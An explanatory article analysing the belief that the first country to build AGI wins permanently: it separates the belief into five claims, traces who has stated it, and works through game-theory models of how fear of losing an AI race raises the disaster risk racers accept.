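# Winner-take-all beliefs about AGI and the perceived cost of losing a race

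## What the belief claims and who has stated it

The winner-take-all belief about artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the view that the first country to build AGI, or the superintelligence that may follow it, gains a decisive and lasting advantage over all others, and that coming second is worth little. The officials, company leaders and writers who hold this belief are mostly Americans who see China as the rival. President Trump expressed it in September 2026, during a debate in Washington over whether to slow AI development, with the slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the slogan as one sign that many Americans now think a race is under way.

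People who believe a rival's victory would be permanent and terrible may think that taking a dangerous shortcut to prevent it is the cautious choice, even when the danger comes from the AI itself. Whether that reasoning is sound depends on exactly what they believe, and they usually combine several separate claims in one sentence.

### The terms

AGI here means AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work; Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. Writers and officials often blur the two. For example, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added that they would "surpass the sharpest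 human minds at every task". An AI that only equals skilled people could meet the first part of that definition but not the second.

The blurring matters because most of the argument for the belief concerns superintelligence, while policymakers talk about a race to AGI. The link between the two would be an intelligence explosion, meaning very fast progress caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. In that case, the first country to reach AGI would use it for AI research and soon have superintelligence as well. Rendall and colleagues allow that superintelligence might instead develop slowly, which would give states time to adapt. They also mention that a few researchers think AGI has already arrived. If those researchers are right, reaching AGI first gave nobody dominance, and the belief can only be about superintelligence.

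The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Superintelligence 7*, written for an online reading group, Katja Grace (2014) summarizes it as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A country with the strongest army in the world does not have a decisive strategic advantage if others can deter it from attacking them.

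### Five claims

The belief comes apart into five claims:

1. An early lead grows: the country ahead in AI capability pulls further away.
2. Better AI turns into military dominance, even over a nuclear power.
3. The dominance lasts.
4. The rival would use it far worse than we would.
5. The rival is in the race and could win.

Together these claims support the conclusion that losing would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe, and that large risks are worth taking to avoid losing. The conclusion depends on all of them. If leads shrink, the runner-up has much the same technology some months later. If AI cannot overcome a nuclear arsenal, the loser may be poorer and weaker, but nobody can conquer it. If dominance fades after ten years, the loser suffers a grave loss but can recover. If the two sides would use their power about equally well, it matters much less to the world which of them gets it,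 though their own citizens may feel otherwise. And if the rival is not racing, or has no real chance of winning, the racer accepts danger for no benefit.

People who talk about "winning AI" usually treat the first two claims as one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists what the United States would have to get right if its government raced to control AI worldwide, and it separates keeping a lead over other countries from converting that lead into a decisive advantage. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt, so they have a reason to make the list long. But these two items are distinct, since a country could have the best models for years without finding a way to disarm anyone.

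Because the conclusion needs every claim, doubt about each one multiplies. Take some invented numbers. Someone who gives each claim a 70% chance, and treats the five as independent, should give the conclusion

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17,

or about 17%. At 90% each, the product is 59%. To think the whole belief more likely than not, one would have to be a little over 87% sure of every part.

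The claims are not independent, which mostly strengthens the believer's case. A fast intelligence explosion would make an early lead more likely to grow and more likely to yield overwhelming weapons. If the first claim has a 70% chance, and each later one has an 85% chance given that those before it are true, the product rises from 17% to 37%. It can't exceed the probability of the least likely claim. Most of the claims can also be partly true. A rival might be only somewhat worse than us, or dominant for thirty years rather than permanently. So the multiplication is a check on overconfidence and does not measure how worried anyone should be, since even a 17% chance of permanent subjugation would alarm any government.

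### The dominance doctrine

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) gives the most systematic account of how people argue for dominance. It collects experts' statements and sorts them into three positions. The paper is by critics of the dominance doctrine, and one of its four authors, Andrea Miotti, leads ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence. Their account of the doctrine still draws heavily on its proponents' own words.

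Holders of the doctrine reason in three steps. First, AI systems become able to do most or all AI research, so human researchers no longer limit the pace. Progress compounds, and any gap in capability between the leader and the rest can only widen. Second, the leader uses its AI to invent and mass-produce military technology, such as new weapons of mass destruction, missile defences good enough to undo mutual deterrence, and cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation. Third, the leader uses this military advantage, by threat or force, to stop every other AI programme.

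These steps match claims 1 to 3, but in this version the dominance lasts because the winner chooses to maintain it, which requires being willing to coerce every other country. Some proponents hope to avoid that coercion by having a coalition of democracies get clearly ahead and then use diplomacy to bring the others into a non-proliferation regime. Amadori and colleagues observe that these writers seldom predict with confidence that the democracies will prevail.

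The three steps are a forecast about technology and don't concern China, dictatorship or democracy. A strategist in Beijing could accept all of them and reach the same conclusion about the United States that an American strategist would reach about China. The steps give one particular country a reason to race only when combined with two claims about its rival, that the rival could win and that it would use its power far worse.

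Beyond the five claims, the doctrine also assumes that whoever builds superintelligence will be able to control it. Amadori and colleagues see this as the main difference from what they call the extinction doctrine, whose adherents largely agree about the pace of progress but expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence, probably fatally. Adherents of their third position, the replacement doctrine, expect AI to take over much human work without giving any country the means to prevail over all others. Even a racer who is unsure of keeping control may go ahead if they think the danger of losing control is smaller than the danger of losing the race.

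### From Bostrom to the "Manhattan Project" proposal

Bostrom asked in 2014 whether a single AI project could come to dictate the future. His answer, as Grace summarises it, depends on how fast AI improves. In past technological races, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. A gap of that size could become decisive if AI went very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Even a follower that started improving rapidly before the leader had finished might still be far inferior when the leader reached superintelligence. Bostrom listed things that could narrow the gap, including the spread of ideas and governments seizing or regulating the winner's gains.

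Bostrom made claim 1 conditionally and explored how dominance might follow and become permanent, but he did not make the claims about the rival. He wrote more about "projects" than countries. He thought a superintelligence was more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage to take charge of the world, and that was the outcome he worried about most.

In a guest note to Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano raised an objection that still applies. New technologies usually spread, because an inventor gains more by selling or leasing them than by hoarding them, and a small group with a technical edge still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. This estimate applies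 less well to a superpower, which starts with a far larger share of the world's resources than any team.

The most famous statement of the belief came three years later. On 1 September 2017 President Vladimir Putin spoke at a lesson for the start of the Russian school year, which the organisers expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch online, according to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017). Of artificial intelligence he said: "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." Some outlets misread this as a plan for Russian conquest, as Meyer (2017) pointed out in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*. The Associated Press (2017) reported that Putin also called it "strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position" and promised that Russia would share its know-how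 with other nations. A president who expects another country to lead has good reason to prefer sharing. Putin was speaking of AI in general, and he did not explain how leading in it would bring dominance. He also did not say that a lead grows, that dominance lasts, or that some particular rival would abuse it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the belief its fullest statement in June 2024, in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about the approach of AGI. In the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail" he makes all five claims:

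- **A lead grows.** He thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in the Gulf War, and that in a rapid intelligence explosion "mere months" might suffice.
- **AI brings military dominance.** He expects the leader to be able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could fire, even those on submarines.
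- **Dominance lasts.** Past dictators had to fear coups and revolts. One with perfectly obedient robot soldiers and police would not. This is mainly an argument about a ruler's grip on his own country, and he argues less for the permanence of rule over others.
- **The rival would be far worse.** He points to the Chinese Communist Party's record, including the mass detention of Uyghurs and the suppression of Hong Kong. Yet he writes, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP", and concedes that it might behave responsibly abroad.
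- **The rival could win.** China could "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". He notes that in a decade it added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total.

Aschenbrenner argues that China could mount an all-out AGI effort, but he assumes that it would choose to. He writes about what will happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party wakes up to AGI, and asks readers to plan for such an effort.

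The first and last items are in tension. Aschenbrenner expects Western companies to be well ahead by default, and if a lead in capability grows by itself, a country that starts behind should lose. But if theft can wipe out the lead, it was not growing in any sense that matters. Both claims can hold only if catching up is feasible before some threshold and impossible after it. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, thinks a "phase change" of this kind is plausible. This view is coherent, but it assumes more than the idea that whoever is ahead stays ahead.

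Aschenbrenner also uses the belief to reject an international treaty on safety, the main alternative to racing. Such a treaty seems "fanciful" to him because governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good. He would offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win.

Four months later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published a milder version in "Machines of Loving Grace". The essay is mostly about AI's benefits. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei said he had tried to describe a civilisation that had dealt with the risks of AI and used it to improve everyone's life. But in a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, he hopes for a world where democracies have the strength to resist conquest or sabotage by autocracies,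 and "may be able to parlay their AI superiority into a durable advantage". The best result would be an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union fell and liberal democracy seemed to have won for good. Amodei hopes the lead will grow and last but says only that it may, and he treats military strength as primarily defensive. He assumes that democracies would use the advantage better. The physicist Max Tegmark, who reports that Amodei and the RAND Corporation call this strategy the "entente", considers it "fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests".

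Companies hold a commercial version of the belief, in which the prize is a market. In a 2023 pitch deck, Anthropic told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

The belief reached official policy advice on 19 November 2024, in the annual report of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on how economic relations with China affect national security, and all twelve members voted for the 2024 report. The report's first of ten key recommendations was for Congress to set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI and obtain it. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give items the project needed a "DX rating", which moves an order to the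 front of a supplier's queue.

The commissioners' written case for this is more limited than the proposal. In the chapter behind the recommendation, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wrote that a country with a lead in key technologies, above all those with first-mover advantages, would "tip the balance of power in its favor" and profit far into the century. This is a claim that a lead brings power, but far less than world domination. The commissioners found the two countries "neck-and-neck" across emerging technologies as a group, but put the United States ahead in AI models and total computing power. None of their key findings on AI describes a Chinese programme to build AGI.

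Commissioner Michael Kuiken made some of the missing claims in spoken remarks. At a hearing reported by The Washington Times (2024), he said that the United States would face a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China got there first. In February 2025, Axios (2025) asked him about the danger that humans might lose control of AGI. He began his answer with who should have the technology: "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." He also granted that there were risks along the way. On whether China could win, he offered a planning assumption, as Aschenbrenner did. He said that the United States should assume it might be surprised at any time by how advanced China was, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report it.

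The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has since shifted its emphasis. Its November 2025 priority list began with a new federal body for economic statecraft (ANI, *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*). *Two Loops*, a commission staff paper from March 2026, repeated the 2024 definition of AGI but focused on China's open models and the data its factories generate. It warned that limits on China's computing power for training might not stop the country from building an advantage in these areas.

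## How the cost of losing sets the risk a racer will accept

How much danger a racer will accept depends on how bad it thinks losing would be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts this on a scale in a model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team values its own success at 1, an AI disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rival. A team with e = 0 does not care who builds the AI as long as it is safe, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) reuses the model and gives the example of e = 0.4, at which a team regards a rival's win as 40% as bad as a disaster.

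The word "enmity" suggests hatred, but a government that bears its rival no ill will can have a high e if it fears what the rival would do with the power. Because the scale runs from success to disaster, e also depends on how bad the disaster would be. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, keep the two judgements apart. In their model a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, and uncontrolled superintelligence is worth −C. Converted to the scale used here, that is

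e = W / (1 + C).

Suppose the winner takes everything, so W = 1. If uncontrolled superintelligence is as far below total defeat as total defeat is below victory (C = 1), then enmity, e, is 0.5. If the gap between defeat and uncontrolled superintelligence is four times the gap between victory and defeat (C = 4), e is 0.2. A person can therefore believe that the loser gets nothing and still have low enmity if they think extinction is much worse than defeat.

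### When holding back hands the rival the win

In the simplest case, racing guarantees a win but carries a probability r of disaster, while holding back gives the rival a safe win. If the racer values its own safe win at 1, disaster at 0 and the rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the cost of losing, then racing is worth 1 − r on average and holding back is worth 1 − e. The racer therefore prefers to race whenever r is smaller than e. The tolerated risk, the highest probability of disaster a racer will accept rather than let the rival win, is e.

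This gives a way to test what people mean. Someone who says that a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as the end of humanity has an e of perhaps 0.9, so they should be willing to accept a 90% chance of ending humanity to prevent that victory. Many people who would agree with the statement would probably refuse the gamble, and if so their real e is lower.

The rival's project may also be dangerous. If it has a disaster risk of q, holding back is worth only (1 − q)(1 − e), and the tolerated risk rises to

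1 − (1 − q)(1 − e).

A racer with no enmity (e = 0) will accept a risk of disaster on its own side up to q, the chance it thinks the rival has of causing one. If q is 0.3, it will accept up to 30%. If e is 0.5 and q is still 0.3, it will accept up to 65%.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the finance scholar David Tan calls the extra motive a "saviour premium". He calculates it as the cost of the disaster multiplied by the difference between the two sides' chances of building a safe system, as the racer estimates them. The more a racer fears an AI disaster, the larger the premium, so the people most worried about AI can have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan sees this reasoning in Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Each has justified competing at the frontier partly by the shortcomings of whoever would otherwise lead, but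 they can't all be right that their own project is the safest.

When both sides reason this way, each can push the other to accept more risk. Suppose each has an e of 0.18 and believes it can win by being slightly more reckless than the other. The first will accept an 18% risk against a perfectly safe rival. The second will then accept 33%, and the first will respond by accepting 45%. Under the formula, the risks keep rising because the tolerated risk is always above the rival's own risk unless e is zero. In practice they rise more slowly, because cutting corners doesn't guarantee victory.

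### When racing only improves the odds

Racing doesn't guarantee a win, and holding back usually leaves some chance of one. Let a be the racer's chance of winning if it holds back and b its chance if it races. Its project has a disaster risk of r0 if it holds back and r if it races. The rival's project has a disaster risk of q, and one of the two projects eventually finishes first.

Holding back is worth

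a(1 − r0) + (1 − a)(1 − e)(1 − q),

and racing is worth

b(1 − r) + (1 − b)(1 − e)(1 − q).

Setting these equal and solving for r gives the tolerated risk:

1 − [a(1 − r0) + (b − a)(1 − e)(1 − q)] / b.

Take a racer who can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 70%. Its cautious project would have a 5% risk of disaster, and its rival's project is safe. With an enmity of 0.9, the tolerated risk is

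1 − [0.5 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1] / 0.7 = 1 − 0.495 / 0.7 ≈ 0.29.

With an enmity of 0.18, the bracketed term is 0.475 + 0.2 × 0.82 = 0.639, and the risk a racer will accept falls to about 9%.

The enmity of 0.9 justified a 90% risk when racing decided the outcome, and it justifies only 29% here. The reason is easier to see with the formula rearranged:

(a/b) × r0 + ((b − a)/b) × [1 − (1 − q)(1 − e)].

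Of every seven races the racer wins when it hurries, it would have won five anyway. In those five, the extra risk gains it nothing, so it should accept no more than the 5% risk it would have run by being careful. Hurrying keeps the rival from winning only in the other two, so the simple rule applies only to them. The tolerated risk is the average of the two limits, weighted five to two. Even a racer with e = 1, who considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster, should accept a risk of only 32%.

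The tolerated risk depends heavily on how much racing changes the odds of winning. If holding back would still leave a 65% chance of winning, a racer with an enmity of 0.9 should tolerate an 11% risk instead of 29%. If holding back would not reduce its chance of winning, it should tolerate 5%, the same as a cautious project. Fear of a careless rival matters most when enmity is low. If the rival has a 20% risk of disaster, the tolerated risk rises from 9% to 13% at an enmity of 0.18, but by less than one percentage point at 0.9, because a racer that dreads the rival's success already has nearly as much reason to prevent it as to prevent a disaster.

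Roussel and colleagues derive the same formula, with r0 and q set to zero, for a state whose rival has paused. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In their model, if two evenly matched states are fairly sure superintelligence can be built, racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. The state should then race only if its e is above roughly 0.39. With W = 1, a state that puts C above about 1.6 should therefore join the pause, even if it is convinced that the winner takes all.

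The 15% is a judgement based on surveys. Roussel and colleagues cite data from more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a one-in-ten chance of disasters on this scale. They admit the surveys are very uncertain. In the worked example above, which has a smaller gain in the odds and a 5% baseline risk, a racer needs an enmity of 0.4 to justify a 15% risk. So if the danger is about 15%, the decision to race depends on whether enmity (e) is nearer 0.9 or 0.18.

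### From the belief to a value of e

The winner-take-all belief supplies the high values. Let P be the probability that a rival's win would be decisive and permanent. Suppose that the loss is 0.9 if it is, because living for ever under the rival's rule would be almost as bad as a disaster, and 0.1 if it is not, because the loser would give up markets and influence but could recover. Then

e = 0.9P + 0.1(1 − P).

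The two losses are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

| Probability that a rival's win is decisive and permanent (P) | Enmity (e) | Tolerated risk if racing wins for certain | Tolerated risk if racing raises the chance of winning from 50% to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 18% | 9% |

Each of the five claims in the belief affects one input to the calculation. The claims that an early lead grows, that it brings military dominance and that the dominance lasts together determine P. Someone who gives each of them a 70% chance and treats them as independent gets a P of 0.34 and an e of 0.37, and would tolerate a 14% risk in the worked example. The claim that the rival would use its power far worse determines the loss of 0.9. If permanent rule by the rival were a loss of only 0.4, even someone certain that the rival's win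 would be permanent should accept no more than a 15% risk. The claim that the rival is in the race and could win determines a, the racer's chance of winning if it holds back.

The belief that the winner takes all matters a great deal, but people may accept a large risk without being fully convinced of it. Rendall and colleagues quote a passage from a strategy for superintelligence by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. The three recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which they take to mean that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. They think similar reasoning in an AI race could lead officials to "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. They write that it would be "global Russian roulette" if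 several powers did this at once.

In the worked example, the tolerated risk reaches 10% when e passes 0.225, which requires a P of only about 16%. An official who thinks a permanent Chinese victory is fairly unlikely but would be terrible could therefore accept a risk of 10% or more by ordinary reasoning. Tolerating a 29% risk requires near certainty that China's victory would be permanent.

Taken literally, the slogan goes further than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang take it. Someone who would truly rather be dead has an e above 1 and, in the simplest case, would choose certain disaster over the rival's safe win. Anyone who thinks permanent tyranny would be worse than extinction holds this position, though few officials would defend it in those words. The disagreement is then about values as well as probabilities.

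The risk a racer accepts depends on the e of whoever makes the decision. A ruler who would lose office, or worse, if the rival won may have a much higher e than most of the country's citizens. People in countries that aren't racing would suffer the disaster in full, but for many of them it might matter little which of the two powers won. If a Brazilian's e were 0.05, the most risk that person should accept in the simplest case is 5%, but the racers have no obligation to consult people outside the race.

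### Two teams that react to each other

The analysis so far has taken the rival's behaviour as given, but in a real race the rival sees the same danger and responds to it. Game theorists often study this with two-player payoff tables, in which each side either races or holds back. Armstrong and colleagues instead let each team choose how careful to be, which shows how much danger a given level of enmity produces once both sides have adjusted to each other.

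Each team has a capability c, which is its talent, money and other resources for building AI. Its value is random, with every value between 0 and a maximum μ equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is c − s, since precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The project succeeds with probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise ends in a disaster for everyone.

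μ determines whether skill or recklessness decides the race. If μ is 10, dropping every precaution gains a team one point, but its rival may be five points ahead. If μ is 1, a team that takes no precautions can match or beat a fully careful rival of any capability. The numbers below use μ = 1 and two teams, which makes the race dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know, and there are three cases.

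If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, all n teams choose the same s. The authors think AI research resembled this when they wrote, in 2013, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Suppose a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. A win is worth s to it and a loss is worth (1 − e)s, so the extra chance is worth ε × se/μ. The cost is the added risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is ε × 1/n. The two balance when

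s = μ / (en),

or at s = 1 if that figure is above 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s. For two teams with μ = 1 and an e of 0.9, s is about 0.56 and the disaster probability is 44%. At any enmity of 0.5 or less both teams take full precautions, because the small gain in the odds isn't worth the danger.

In the second case each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rival's. With two teams, the balance between gain and cost becomes

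se = x(1 − s′),

where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is s = x/(1 + e), so weak teams take the fewest precautions. A weak team rarely wins and so rarely pays for its recklessness, while the cut in safety improves its odds as much as it would improve anyone's. The winner is always the more capable team. With μ = 1 its capability averages two-thirds, so its safety averages (2/3)/(1 + e), and the probability of disaster is

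1 − 2 / (3(1 + e)).

For n teams and any μ below ne − e + 1, the same steps give 1 − nμ / ((n + 1)(ne − e + 1)).

In the third case everyone knows everyone's capability, and what matters is the gap Δ between the best team and the second best. The second team can overtake only by taking a safety level at least Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to the second team and losing is worth (1 − e)s. It stops trying once s is no higher than Δ/e. So the leader takes exactly that much safety, or full safety if the gap is at least e. With a gap of 0.3, a leader facing a rival with an enmity of 0.9 runs a two-thirds chance of disaster. If the rival's enmity is 0.18, the leader can be completely safe and still win. Averaging over all possible gaps gives, when e is no greater than μ,

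1 − μ / (e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e(n + 1)μⁿ).

Applying the three formulas to the enmities from the previous table gives these probabilities of disaster for two teams with μ = 1:

| What the teams know | e = 0.9 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 65% | 56% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 63% | 42% | 17% |

A weaker belief makes the race safer in every row. When the teams know everyone's capability, moving from certainty that a rival's win is permanent (e = 0.9) to a 10% chance of it (e = 0.18) lowers the danger from 63% to 17%. When they know only their own, the same change lowers it from 65% to 44%, and the formula never gives a danger below one-third, however small e becomes. This is because weak teams gamble, and stronger teams then cut their own precautions to stay ahead. A strong team does this even with hardly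 any enmity, because otherwise a more reckless team might win. Fear of a careless rival also raised the tolerated risk earlier, but here the game itself makes the rival careless.

Both teams also do badly by their own standards. With an enmity of 0.9 and full knowledge, each can expect a value of about 0.20 from the race, compared with 0.55 if both took full precautions. Full precautions on both sides would remove the risk of disaster and leave each team's chance of winning unchanged. Neither team can reach this outcome alone, because a team that took full precautions while its close rival did not would lose the race.

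### What changes the danger besides enmity

Armstrong and colleagues highlight their unexpected finding that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. The race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Whether it is worse for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on e and μ. If capability matters three times as much as in the table (μ = 3) and e is 0.9, the probability of disaster is 13% when teams know only their own capability and 27% when they know everyone's. When teams know only their own, the danger comes only if both happen to be weak, which is rarer than the two being close in capability, the situation that creates danger when they know everyone's.

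That conclusion depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept the model's structure but added luck, so a state with a lower score can still win. They call a race "decisive" when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also found that letting states see each other's capabilities usually makes the race safer, because states that learn they are far apart compete less. States that learn they are close cut their precautions drastically, but this effect outweighs the first only when the race is highly decisive.

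Under the winner-take-all belief, a small lead can matter in two ways. A small lead may make it nearly certain who finishes first, which is decisiveness. Finishing first by a small margin may also bring lasting dominance, which is part of enmity. People who say that a lead of a few months could settle everything often mean both, and each makes the race more dangerous by itself.

The probability of disaster also depends on the number of teams. With five teams instead of two, an enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1, the formulas give a probability between 78% and 82% in all three cases. With an enmity of 0.18, it ranges from zero if the teams know nothing about capabilities to 52% if each knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams to reduce their number, and building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims to reduce enmity.

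### Where the model is weakest

In the model, the race ends when somebody wins, and the runner-up gets 1 − e whether it would have finished a week later or ten years later. Roussel and colleagues list the same simplification among the limits of their model. In reality, a close second might copy the winner's system, negotiate from a strong position or cause a disaster of its own. If second place is worth more the closer it is, then e should be lower in a tight race, where danger in the model is highest. But if the runner-up keeps building, its precautions matter too. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let both sides affect safety, they found that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's share of the influence grows.

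The model also gives both teams the same enmity. This is convenient but hard to defend for a race between two countries, because one may think defeat would be permanent and the other may not. The difference could matter in the third case, where the leader chooses its level of safety so that the second team won't try to overtake. The e in Δ/e is therefore the second team's enmity. To stay ahead, a leader with moderate fears has to give up enough safety to deter a follower with extreme fears, so one side's belief would endanger both. Whether China's leaders see an American victory as a permanent defeat is a separate question, and the evidence comes from their conduct.

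The model excludes enmities above 1, which the paper describes as teams hating each other so much that they prefer a disaster to the other's triumph. The only explanation given is that such cases are beyond the paper's scope. The model therefore can't represent the literal meaning of "Better dead than Red".

The last big simplification is that each team chooses its safety once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states deploy a technology before they have learned to limit its risks, and finds that a close race isn't always the most dangerous kind. If the two states are only moderately hostile, the state behind will avoid a risky technology unless it catches up. If they are highly hostile and the gap is modest, the state behind will cut corners as a gamble for advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

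*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can adjust their speed as they go. Their AI may run ahead of a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate, and the further ahead it runs, the greater the danger of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. When the danger is low, racing forever is the only stable outcome under certain conditions. When it is intermediate, the firms may either race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other. A later paper on the same problem, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), summarizes the model as ruling out perpetual racing when the danger is high, and adds that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain.

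### When a worse disaster does not deter

Fudenberg and Koh's result is reassuring because firms slow down if the danger is large enough. Tan reaches the opposite conclusion. In his model, the first country to deploy AGI takes nearly the whole prize and the second gets about nothing, because he assumes AGI would let the winner dominate every field. If the AI is unsafe, both countries are ruined equally. He then asks when each country would rather deploy AGI than let the other do so.

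Suppose, with invented numbers, that deploying an AI costs 10, that the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and that an unsafe one would cost each side 200. The expected cost of ruin is 40. Both sides bear it whoever deploys, so it cancels out when a racer compares leading with following. The racer will deploy if the prize is worth more than 12.5, which is the cost of 10 divided by the 80% chance of success. Counting the ruin, deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 62.5. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". With a prize of 50, deploying first has an expected value of −10 and letting the rival deploy first has one of −40, so a rational racer deploys despite expecting a loss.

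Making the disaster worse raises the upper threshold but not the lower one, so the range in which countries race against their own interest gets wider. Tan concludes that a limited AI accident, or "warning shot", would not stop the race, because it would not change the prize for coming first.

One might think that a share of zero for the second mover means an enmity of 1, and that this drives the result. It doesn't. If winning is worth V, following is worth 0 and ruin costs D, then, leaving out the cost of deployment,

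e = V / (V + D).

With a prize of 50 and a ruin of 200, e is only 0.2. The deterrent disappears under the assumption that if one side waits, the other will deploy straight away and just as dangerously, so q equals r. Racing is then worth 1 − r and waiting is worth (1 − r)(1 − e), so racing is better for any e above zero, whatever the risk. If the rival's AI were certain to be safe, following would be worth 0, and a racer would deploy only when the prize passed 62.5, the threshold that rises with the cost of disaster. Tan assumes that waiting can't make anyone safer, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm that slows down can reduce the danger.

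Tan's assumption fits the last days of a race between two equally careless rivals, both ready to deploy. It fits less well when one side is clearly behind, or when restraint by one makes restraint by the other more likely. Tan partly agrees, writing that if reliable monitoring showed that a rival was far from being able to deploy, the leader could go back to weighing the danger in the ordinary way. But he expects the pressure to return near the end of the race, when a side that sees it is about to lose may deploy an unsafe system itself.

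His main remedy is to make losing less bad. With the numbers above, guaranteeing the second mover about 44% of the prize would remove the suicide region, and an equal split would remove the incentive to go first. Bova and colleagues had already added a similar idea for companies to the Armstrong model. Under a "windfall clause", firms promise to give part of any enormous AI profits to good causes. Losers care about those causes too, so the difference between winning and losing shrinks. If firms with an enmity of 0.9 pledge half the prize, and regard the prize going to those causes as 40% as bad as a disaster, their effective enmity falls to about 0.56. With two teams that know each other's capabilities, the probability of disaster then falls from 63% to 46%.

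Bova and colleagues find that firms seldom gain by leaving a scheme to share the winnings once they learn who is ahead. The scheme is harder to enforce after somebody has won, because a firm with that much money might be able to frustrate the courts. A country with a decisive strategic advantage would face no court and could cancel the arrangement at any time. The people most convinced that such an advantage is coming therefore have the least reason to trust a promise to share it.

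## Whether an early lead in AI grows or shrinks

The winner-take-all belief starts from the claim that the country ahead in AI capability pulls further away. In the earlier worked example, someone who gives each of the first three claims a 70% chance tolerates a 14% risk of disaster. Halving the chance of this claim to 35% lowers the tolerated risk to 10%. The main argument for the claim is the intelligence explosion, and the main argument against it is that rivals can copy AI cheaply. Whether a lead grows also depends on how one measures it. America can stay six months ahead while the gap in capability widens, and China can be a few months behind with about a ninth of America's computing power.

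### How a gap of months becomes a gap in capability

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965. A machine better than every person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could then build an even better one.

AI is already helping to improve AI, though gradually. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives examples of AI finding a more efficient way to multiply matrices, writing code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them. When a company uses its current model this way, the next model arrives sooner or is more capable. That model can take over more of the research, and the one after it may arrive sooner still.

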